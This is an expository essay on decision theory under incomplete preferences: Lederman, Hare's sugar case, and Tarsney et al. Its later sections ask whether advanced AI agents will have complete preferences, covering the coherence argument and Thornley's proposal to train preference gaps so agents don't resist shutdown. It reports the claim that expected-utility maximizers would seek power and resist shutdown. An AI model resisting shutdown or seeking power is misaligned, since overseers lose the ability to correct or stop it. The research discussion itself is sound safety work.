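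If preferences are complete, negative dominance is hard to deny. An agent that doesn't prefer any outcome of one lottery to any outcome of another then regards every outcome of the second as at least as good as every outcome of the first, so preferring the first lottery would be absurd. An agent with gaps may lack a preference between two outcomes without regarding either as at least as good as the other, so the principle needs a separate defense for such agents.

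### Lederman's impossibility result

An obvious response is to blame the averaging, which ignores how the scores are distributed among the outcomes. A toss between (14, 14) and (6, 6) also averages 10 on both scales, but it might give the agent an outcome it prefers to A−. It seems reasonable to prefer that toss to A− while having no preference between A− and the toss between B and D.

Lederman's main result shows that an agent can't escape the conflict just by rejecting averages of this kind. It concerns five conditions, which Lederman states for features of outcomes, such as numbers of apples and oranges, but which apply equally to the two scales:

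- Pareto: the agent weakly prefers an option that scores at least as high on both scales.
- Converse Pareto: it weakly prefers an option *only* if that option scores at least as high on both scales.
- Unidimensional Expectations: if a lottery's outcomes differ on only one scale, the agent is indifferent between the lottery and its average.
- Independence: mixing each of two lotteries with a third in the same proportions never changes how the agent ranks them.
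- Negative dominance.

No agent can satisfy all five. The proof, with numbers that fit the example, runs as follows.

1. A toss between (13, 9) and (5, 9) varies only the first score and averages (9, 9), so the agent is indifferent between this toss and A−. The same is true of a toss between (9, 13) and (9, 5).
2. By independence, the agent is also indifferent between A− and a lottery that gives each of these four outcomes an equal chance.
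3. Improve that lottery by replacing (5, 9) with (5, 13) and (9, 5) with (13, 5). By Pareto and independence, the agent prefers the improved lottery to A−.
4. The agent is indifferent between (7, 13) and a toss between (9, 13) and (5, 13), and between (13, 7) and a toss between (13, 9) and (13, 5). By independence, it therefore prefers a toss between (7, 13) and (13, 7) to A−.
5. But it has a gap between A− and (7, 13), and another between A− and (13, 7). It therefore violates negative dominance.

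The same conflict arises under weaker conditions. The agent may let a large gain on one scale outweigh a small loss on the other, as long as it still has gaps for some trades like those in step 5. It may also be averse to risk on each scale. A more important assumption is that the agent has gaps both when it gains on the first scale and loses on the second and when it does the reverse. A defender of gaps could deny this, but an agent with a gap between A− and B would then have to rank D against A−, which is hard to justify if it treats the two scales alike.

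### Giving up independence

Lederman keeps both gaps and negative dominance and gives up independence. On the resulting theory, an agent who can rank all of a lottery's possible outcomes against one another values the lottery at its average. The agent here cannot rank B against D, so it need not prefer the toss to A−. Lederman proves that this rule is consistent with negative dominance.

The theory has odd results, though. The agent is indifferent between A− and each of the two tosses in step 1, but not between A− and an even chance of facing one toss or the other. People usually defend violations of independence by saying that mixing lotteries can take away the security of a guaranteed result, as in the earlier example with the certain $3,000. Lederman doesn't see how that explanation could apply here. The theory also lacks a simple utility formula, and it is still unclear whether one underlying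 idea can justify its axioms.

Giving up independence also weakens the defense against money pumps. Petersen's theorems for trees with chance events don't cover agents that follow Lederman's theory, because those agents don't always average their scores.

Negative dominance looks less attractive when a choice recurs. Suppose the agent chooses between A− and the toss twice, and its scores on each scale are added together. Taking A− both times gives (18, 18). Tossing both times gives (20, 20) half the time, and otherwise (28, 12) or (12, 28). Since (20, 20) beats (18, 18), the agent may prefer two tosses to taking A− twice, even though preferring one toss to taking A− once would violate negative dominance. Over a hundred choices, always tossing has about a 99 percent chance of doing better on both scales than always taking A−.

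### Giving up negative dominance

The usual model of incomplete preferences, which uses a set of utility functions, satisfies independence. If the agent also averages each scale separately, it must violate negative dominance. It then prefers a gamble to a sure thing even though it knows it won't prefer the gamble's outcome to the sure thing.

This seems a minor problem for the undecided agent in the example. The agent would value the toss at 10 and A− at 9 whether it settled on the first scale, the second, or any weighted average of the two. Negative dominance therefore forbids a preference that the agent would have whichever scale it chose.

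Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, give an everyday counterexample to negative dominance. A new employee can choose either a salary of $160,000 with 35 days of vacation or a gamble with equal chances of $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and vacation linearly would presumably prefer the sure package. Yet they might not prefer it to either of the gamble's possible outcomes. Francis and Gustafsson object that negative dominance requires people to care about whether they prefer an outcome overall, in addition to the money and vacation that make it preferable.

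Gustafsson thus rejects a principle that others could use against preference gaps. But he and Francis think it far from clear that rationality permits gaps, and they ask in their paper how an agent should treat gambles if rationality does permit them.

### Hare's sugar case

Their main target is a principle that compares gambles separately for each way the world might turn out. In the simplest case, which has no gaps, "sugar" pays $4 if a fair coin lands heads and $2 if it lands tails, while "no sugar" pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. "No sugar" pays more on tails, but "sugar" offers an even chance of $4 or $2 and "no sugar" an even chance of $3 or $1, so anyone who likes money should choose "sugar".

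Stochastic dominance supports this choice. Roughly, one gamble stochastically dominates another if we can pair up their equally likely outcomes so that the first gamble's outcome is at least as good in every pair and better in some. The principle requires the agent to prefer the dominating gamble, whichever side of the coin brings which prize. (Textbooks usually define dominance by the chance of getting something at least as good as each possible outcome. Lederman reports Jeffrey Russell's point that this definition can go wrong when there are gaps, by favoring a gamble that might bring something worse than any outcome of its rival.)

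In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) raised the problem for agents with preference gaps. In the two-scale example, with B+ at (15, 7), the case looks like this.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsweetened | A (10, 10) | B (14, 6) | 12, 8 |
| Sweetened | B+ (15, 7) | A+ (11, 11) | 13, 9 |

Stochastic dominance requires the agent to prefer the sweetened gamble. But the agent has no preference between B+ and A if the coin lands heads, and none between A+ and B if it lands tails. Statewise maximality permits an agent to lack a preference for a gamble if it may lack a preference for that gamble's outcome in every state. If rationality permits gaps like these, then statewise maximality permits the agent not to prefer the sweetened gamble, so the two principles cannot both be true.

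Negative dominance is weaker and doesn't conflict with stochastic dominance here. It allows the agent to prefer the sweetened gamble because the agent prefers A+ to A. Lederman's theory therefore includes both principles.

Hare presents the problem as a choice between two ways of extending standard decision theory, and sets out both. A review of *The Limits of Kindness*, Hare's 2013 book, calls the two positions prospectism and deferentialism. A deferentialist thinks you may adopt the attitude you know you would have if you were better informed. On this view, you need not have a preference now, since you would have none after seeing the coin.

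Francis and Gustafsson reply that this kind of deference fails in simpler cases. Suppose one gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. You should be indifferent between the gambles now, even though you know that you won't be indifferent between their outcomes once you have seen the coin.

A deferentialist might instead argue that only final outcomes matter, so a state in which you prefer neither outcome should count for neither gamble. Francis and Gustafsson think this reasoning leads to a stronger rule, that you must prefer a gamble whose outcome you prefer in some state and disprefer in none. That rule produces a cycle when three states are equally likely:

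| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A+ | B | A |
| G2 | A | A+ | B |
| G3 | B | A | A+ |

G1 beats G2 in state 1, G2 beats G3 in state 2, and G3 beats G1 in state 3. In every other comparison, the agent has a preferential gap between the two outcomes. The agent would have to prefer G1 to G2, G2 to G3, and G3 to G1.

Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly for stochastic dominance in Hare's case. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone gets an apple or some poison. Nobody should care whether heads brings the apple and tails the poison, or the reverse. The same is true of an orange and the poison. The argument then adds transitivity and the sure-thing principle, under which an agent may ignore states where two gambles have the same outcome. Francis and Gustafsson show that, given these principles, nobody should care which side of the coin brings the apple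 and which brings the orange, even if they have a gap between the fruits.

By the same reasoning, the agent should be indifferent between the original unsweetened gamble and a version with A and B swapped. The sweetened gamble gives a better outcome than the swapped version on both heads and tails, so the agent must also prefer the sweetened gamble to the original.

A defender of gaps who keeps statewise maximality has to reject transitivity, the sure-thing principle or the claim about the apple and the poison. Dropping statewise maximality seems better. An agent that compares average scores already prefers the sweetened gamble, and so does an agent that follows Lederman's theory. In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), the philosopher Christian Tarsney also holds that stochastic dominance gives the right result in Hare's case.

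### From one agent to two people

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use negative dominance to argue against incomparable *value*, replacing independence with a principle about what is good for people. Suppose that a particular life as an artist (A) and a particular life as a banker (B) are incomparable, and that a coin decides how two people will live.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails | Average of combined scores |
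|---|---|---|---|
| Split lives | A for Ann, B for Bob: (24, 16) | B for Ann, A for Bob: (24, 16) | 24, 16 |
| Matching lives | A+ for both: (22, 22) | B for both: (28, 12) | 25, 17 |

Under split lives, each person has an even chance of A or B. Under matching lives, each has an even chance of A+ or B, which is better for both of them. Tarsney and colleagues appeal to Personal Good, the principle that a lottery is better overall if it gives someone a stochastically dominant prospect, gives everyone else one at least as good, and changes nobody's chance of existing. This principle implies that matching lives is better. But neither (22, 22) nor (28, 12) is better than (24, 16), so negative dominance implies that matching lives is not better.

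The proof also assumes that if two outcomes differ only in one person's life, and the two versions of that life are incomparable, then the outcomes are incomparable too. It also assumes that some small improvements don't remove this incomparability. Replacing the two people with two groups extends the argument to other sources of incomparability, such as trade-offs between total welfare and equality.

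Someone who believes in incomparable value could reject Personal Good. Egalitarians already have a reason to reject it, because it can rank a lottery that always leaves one person well off and the other badly off above one that always treats them equally. But that reason is unrelated to incomparability, and it doesn't help here because matching lives always gives both people equally good lives.

Tarsney and colleagues think it more natural to reject negative dominance and keep a weaker version. On the weaker version, one lottery is better than another only if, on every admissible way of completing the rankings, some outcome of the first beats some outcome of the second, though the outcomes may differ from one completion to the next. If A is at least as good as B, giving both people A+ beats splitting the lives, and if B is better, giving both people B does. The toss between B and D passes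 the same test against A−. Tarsney and colleagues conjecture that in finite cases this version is compatible with their other premises. Rejecting negative dominance means giving up deferentialism, because the principle that deferentialists rely on entails negative dominance. Anyone persuaded by Francis and Gustafsson has already given up deferentialism.

The two principles also face an objection that doesn't depend on gaps. Tarsney and colleagues describe two lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes and no limit on the number of people. Each possible person, if they exist, has a two-thirds chance of a good life under the first lottery and a one-third chance under the second. Yet total welfare is certain to be negative under the first lottery and positive under the second. If total welfare determines which outcomes are better, Personal Good ranks the first lottery higher, which negative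 dominance rules out. So at least one of the principles has exceptions even when all outcomes are comparable.

The argument bears on preference only indirectly. Someone torn between two careers for themselves is not choosing prospects for two people, so Personal Good does not apply. The argument applies more directly to a benevolent agent that wants its preferences to match what is better overall. If value is complete, there is a complete ranking for those preferences to match, though the agent may not know what it is.

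The argument is harder to make within a single life, with two decades in place of Ann and Bob. Suppose an agent can either split her career between art and banking or toss a coin to decide between two decades of slightly better-paid art and two decades of banking. Even if the coin toss offers a better prospect for each decade, it need not offer a better prospect for the whole life, because people can reasonably care about how the parts of a life fit together.

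## Whether advanced AI agents would have complete preferences

Gustafsson defends the claim that rational agents must have complete preferences. AI safety researchers have mostly cared about a different claim, that capable AI agents will have them. Neither claim implies the other. Even if rationality requires complete preferences, an AI agent might be irrational, as many people are. And an agent might have complete preferences because of how its designers trained it, even if rationality permits incomplete ones.

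The usual case for the prediction is the coherence argument. *There are no coherence theorems* sets out to refute the following version of it.

1. Unless an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies, which leave it worse off in some respect it cares about, and better off in none, than another available strategy would.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
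3. So such agents will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

An agent with incomplete preferences cannot be represented as an expected utility maximizer, so the argument that advanced AI agents will be representable this way would rule out incomplete preferences. Its proponents usually add that expected utility maximizers will tend to seek power and resist shutdown.

Thornley traces step 1 to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who wrote in 2007 that an agent must have a utility function to avoid "vulnerabilities". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to spread the argument, gives the example of an agent that pays a cent to throw a switch and another cent to throw it back. He expects strong, general optimization to remove any incoherence that people could easily predict. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker version, in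 which agents are under pressure to become coherent but are not guaranteed to do so. She allows that an incoherent agent may never face the situations in which it would lose.

### What the cited theorems assume

Thornley objects that no theorem states step 1. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The theorem takes completeness as a premise and does not involve dominated strategies. Leonard Savage's theorem is of the same kind, though it also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief.

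The complete class theorem comes closest to what the argument needs. Suppose someone must decide whether to carry an umbrella, and the table gives the utility of each policy.

| Policy | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Carry a good umbrella | 6 | 6 |
| Carry no umbrella | 2 | 10 |
| Carry a leaky umbrella | 5 | 5 |

The leaky umbrella is dominated, and no probability of rain would make it the best choice. The good umbrella is best if the probability of rain is at least 50 percent, and carrying no umbrella is best if it is at most 50 percent. According to the general theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every circumstance a nonzero probability. This result is impressive because it derives the probabilities solely from the avoidance of dominated policies.

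But the theorem takes the utilities as given. It assumes complete and transitive preferences, which allow a single number in each cell, but the agent in the two-scale example would need two numbers per cell. As Thornley explains, the proof then fails because a list of numbers, one for each circumstance, cannot represent the agent's policy without a single utility function. The proof derives the probabilities from a plane that separates the available policies from those that would dominate the agent's own, and without the list there is no such plane.

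Thornley argues that Omohundro's own derivation has a similar gap. Omohundro overlooks completeness, so he treats any transitive set of preferences as a full ranking. He also mistakes the absence of cycles for transitivity. The agent in the two-scale example has transitive preferences without cycles, but it still doesn't rank A against B.

### Shah's theorem

The AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied in the comments that Thornley had distinguished theorems from arguments incorrectly. He argued that every theorem has the form "suppose X, then Y", so relying on assumptions doesn't stop a result from being a theorem. He then offered a small coherence theorem of his own, as *There are no coherence theorems* records.

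Suppose an agent can say, for any two possible worlds, how much it would pay to move from one to the other, and nobody can lead it around a loop of worlds and collect a positive total. If the agent would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from world 2 to world 3, then it would not also pay to move from world 3 back to world 1, because the three payments would add up to a positive total around a loop.

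Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, and an agent without cycles can still fail to be an expected utility maximizer. Shah himself said that his setup had completeness built in, because the agent names an amount for every move. But naming an amount for every move may not require completeness. The agent in the two-scale example could pay up to one point on each scale to move from A− to A, but require a payment of four points to move from A to B, and the same to move back. Nobody can profit by leading it around in a loop, so it satisfies Shah's condition. With a single utility function, though, the price of moving from A to B would be the negative of the price of moving back. This agent's prices instead have a spread between them, like the buying and selling prices of Mandler's mug owner, and that spread is the preference gap.

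By the end of the exchange, Shah and Thornley agreed that an agent with complete preferences that avoids dominated strategies must be representable as maximizing expected utility. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake by omitting the completeness condition. Shah thought it unreasonable to expect an English summary of a theorem to list every condition. That is fair in general, but completeness is a large part of what the coherence argument is supposed to prove, and a theorem that assumes complete preferences can't establish whether advanced agents will have them.

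Shah had also criticized the coherence argument years earlier. He argued that any behavior maximizes some utility function, so calling an agent a maximizer predicts nothing, and that the case for AI risk needs a separate argument that AI systems will have goals. Thornley uses the same point in *There are no coherence theorems*. Suppose an agent pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavors, it is wasting money and we might expect it to stop, but if it cares about sequences of trades, it may be getting what it wants. The coherence argument therefore needs an assumption about what the agent's preferences are about, and given that assumption, an observer can also detect gaps in those preferences.

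### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing step. He said that if an agent's preferences were circular, he would collect a penny at each trade. If the agent couldn't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump. He didn't expect the agent to object, since it had no preference between them. He said that adding the complete class theorem to this argument yields at least one coherence theorem.

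The part about gaps assumes that an agent with no preference accepts any trade it is offered. An indifferent agent does, as does a myopic one that follows the permissive rule, but an agent that refuses anything worse than what it has already turned down does not. Thornley cited that last policy in reply. Another commenter wrote that an agent that finds two goods incomparable "definitely may object".

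Yudkowsky replied that it matters whether agents are dominated, not whether a theorem can represent them. He said that a rock also escapes the complete class theorem because it has no preferences. He wanted to see a powerful agent that steers the future, is not dominated, and still cannot be viewed as a maximizer. Thornley answered that a rock is a poor comparison because one can represent it as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. He then described an agent "as powerful and future-steering as you like" that prefers A to A− and has a preferential gap between each of them and B. Yudkowsky asked what such an agent would do, and the exchange ended without a worked example.

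### Many choices whose results add up

The two-scale example helps both sides. In the single-souring pump, an agent that follows Thornley's policy ends up with A or B, neither of which is dominated. But each also looks like the choice of some maximizer, since A is best on the second scale and B is best on the first. An observer therefore has to compare several choices to see a gap.

Suppose the agent chooses A over B on Monday and B over A+ on Tuesday. These choices don't fit any single ranking, because A+ is better than A. If the agent cares about each day's result separately, it has lost nothing. Suppose instead that it cares about its total scores across both days.

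| Monday | Tuesday | Total scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | 21, 21 |
| B | A+ | 25, 17 |
| B | B | 28, 12 |
| A | B | 24, 16 |

Taking B on Monday and A+ on Tuesday now dominates the last plan, the only one that reveals a gap. Each of the other three plans is best for some fixed weighting of the scales. The second, for instance, is best if the first scale gets between 50 and 62.5 percent of the weight. The mathematics behind the complete class theorem generalizes this, with scales in place of circumstances. If an agent can also randomize between plans, every undominated plan maximizes some weighted average of the agent's scales.

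This supports much of Yudkowsky's position. An agent that foresees a long series of choices, cares about the totals and avoids dominated plans will trade one scale against the other at a consistent rate, as if its preferences were complete. A critic of Thornley similarly objected that an agent facing many possible trades must complete its preferences in advance or risk following a dominated strategy.

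The agent may still have preferential gaps. Nothing fixes the rate before the agent picks a plan, and it might pick a different plan if it faced a different series of choices. Thornley answered this complaint much as he answered the contract argument. He argued that an agent that knows of a better plan can choose it and keep its gaps, while an agent that doesn't know of one has no reason to change its preferences because of the loss. The argument also doesn't apply where results can't be added together, or where the agent doesn't foresee the later choices.

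A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* similarly conjectured that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences behaves as if it picked a utility function at random before a game and then stuck to it. Thornley thought this sounded right and matched it to a known theorem. The agent has to stick to the same function, because if it picked again at each node, it could lose in the single-souring pump.

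### Whether training or competition would close the gaps

Refuting the coherence argument removes one reason to expect complete preferences, but others might remain. When a commenter suggested that anyone who builds the most powerful agent they can, without understanding it well, will probably get something very close to an expected utility maximizer, Thornley replied that this "could well be right". He was arguing against the idea that a powerful agent that starts with incomplete preferences will later complete them to avoid being money-pumped. The philosopher Adam Bales, who commented on a draft of Thornley's post, has also argued that the inference from avoiding exploitation to maximizing expected utility fails, though he takes a somewhat different view of money pumps.

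Money pumps can only push an agent to complete its preferences if someone or something runs them. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* asks who would do this to a superintelligence. Most pumps are contrived and wouldn't occur without an adversary. An agent might lose money in financial markets by trading inconsistently, but it could become careful there without completing all its other preferences. Rival AI systems are a more plausible source of pressure, but they would only push the agent to stop losing, which it can do by changing how it chooses. Giving up a preference is also bad by the agent's own standards.

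Thornley now doubts his earlier assumption that advanced agents would know in advance which trades they will face. Surprise offers can hurt an agent with intransitive preferences, like the agent that took Z over X and then swapped Z for Y, which it liked less than X. Thornley grants that such surprises may give us reason to expect transitive preferences. They are much weaker evidence for completeness, since an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences can remember what it turned down and refuse anything it likes less.

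Memory uses resources, though, and a commenter urged Thornley to count the resources his policy needs. Completing preferences can take resources too. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences that didn't seem very dumb. Nuño Sempere offered three candidates: a system that would need too many resources to rank everything, one that copies the incomplete preferences of humans, and one that falls back on a default action in situations unlike its training. Another commenter imagined an agent that would have to think a hundred times longer to complete its preferences properly, and would end up with intransitive preferences if it completed them arbitrarily. Completing them arbitrarily would be a mistake, because intransitive preferences can be easier to exploit than incomplete ones.

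Sempere's first candidate is the least convincing, because on Gustafsson's view of preferences as dispositions, an agent that skips a comparison to save effort may have no gap in its preferences. Some readers also expect capable agents to make the comparison when the stakes are high. One of them thought it unnatural for an advanced system to choose A and B equally often, and A+ and B equally often, yet always choose A+ over A. This reader thought learned heuristics would normally favor one option.

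That seems a reasonable guess if designers don't try to train gaps into an agent's preferences. A system trained to get the highest possible score is pushed to treat every difference as a gain or a loss in that score. But designers choose what to reward, and Thornley and his coauthors have trained simple agents in grid worlds to choose randomly between longer and shorter runs while pursuing their goals effectively within each. So such gaps may be unlikely to appear by accident but possible to train.

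### Evidence from language models

Measurements of existing systems give the prediction some support. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that larger language models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, though some of the models' goals were unappealing. *Revealed Rationality* also cites a 2026 finding by Qiu and colleagues that language models fail to apply Bayes' rule correctly but improve dramatically after training on a Bayesian model's predictions, so training can remove some departures from the standard theory. The paper warns, however, that a model can satisfy the axioms while pursuing misaligned objectives.

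How much we can learn about preference gaps from such results depends on the test. A model that must choose between two options will always give an answer, so an experimenter who treats every answer as a preference will find complete preferences whether or not the model has them. Repeating the question helps only a little, so the experimenter also needs the sweetening test.

| Choice | Agent with gaps that picks at random | Agent whose estimate of B fluctuates |
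|---|---|---|
| A or B | A 50% | A 50% |
| A+ or B | A+ 50% | A+ 54% |
| A+ or A | A+ 100% | A+ 100% |
| B or B− | B 100% | B 53% |

The agent in the last column values everything on a single scale, on which A is worth exactly 10 and B is worth 10 on average. Each time it considers a B option, it makes a fresh estimate with a standard deviation of 10 points. Its choices between A options and B options look much like those of an agent with gaps, and only the last row clearly separates the two. A noisy model could therefore be mistaken for one with gaps if the experimenter left that row out.

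Even with the full set of questions, an experimenter cannot distinguish an agent with gaps in its preferences from one that picks a scale at random before every answer. To tell them apart, the experimenter would have to describe the whole single-souring pump in advance and see whether the model ever ends up with A−. A language model's answer may also change with the wording or order of the options, and such a change need not reflect any attitude toward the options themselves.

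### Why shutdown depends on the answer

Thornley wants AI agents that are useful but don't resist being shut down, and as *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* notes, his proposal relies on preference gaps. He would train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, meaning those in which the agent runs for the same time before shutdown. Suppose the A trajectories end after one hour and the B trajectories after two. The agent works hard to get A+ rather than A, and B rather than B−, but no small reward makes it prefer a later shutdown to an earlier one, so it has no reason to give up reward to prevent or hasten shutdown. In his 2025 statement of the proposal, Thornley argues that such an agent, given some further conditions, maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. An agent with complete preferences could be indifferent between A and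 B, but then it would prefer B to A−, and would give up a small enough amount of reward to run for the second hour. If training or competition closed the gaps, the agent would gain reasons like this to influence when it is shut down. The argument from adding up results is less of a threat here because a trajectory covers the agent's whole run, and its length is settled only once. The argument could matter more for a system that cares about the total achieved by many copies of itself, since shutting down one copy would then be one result among many.
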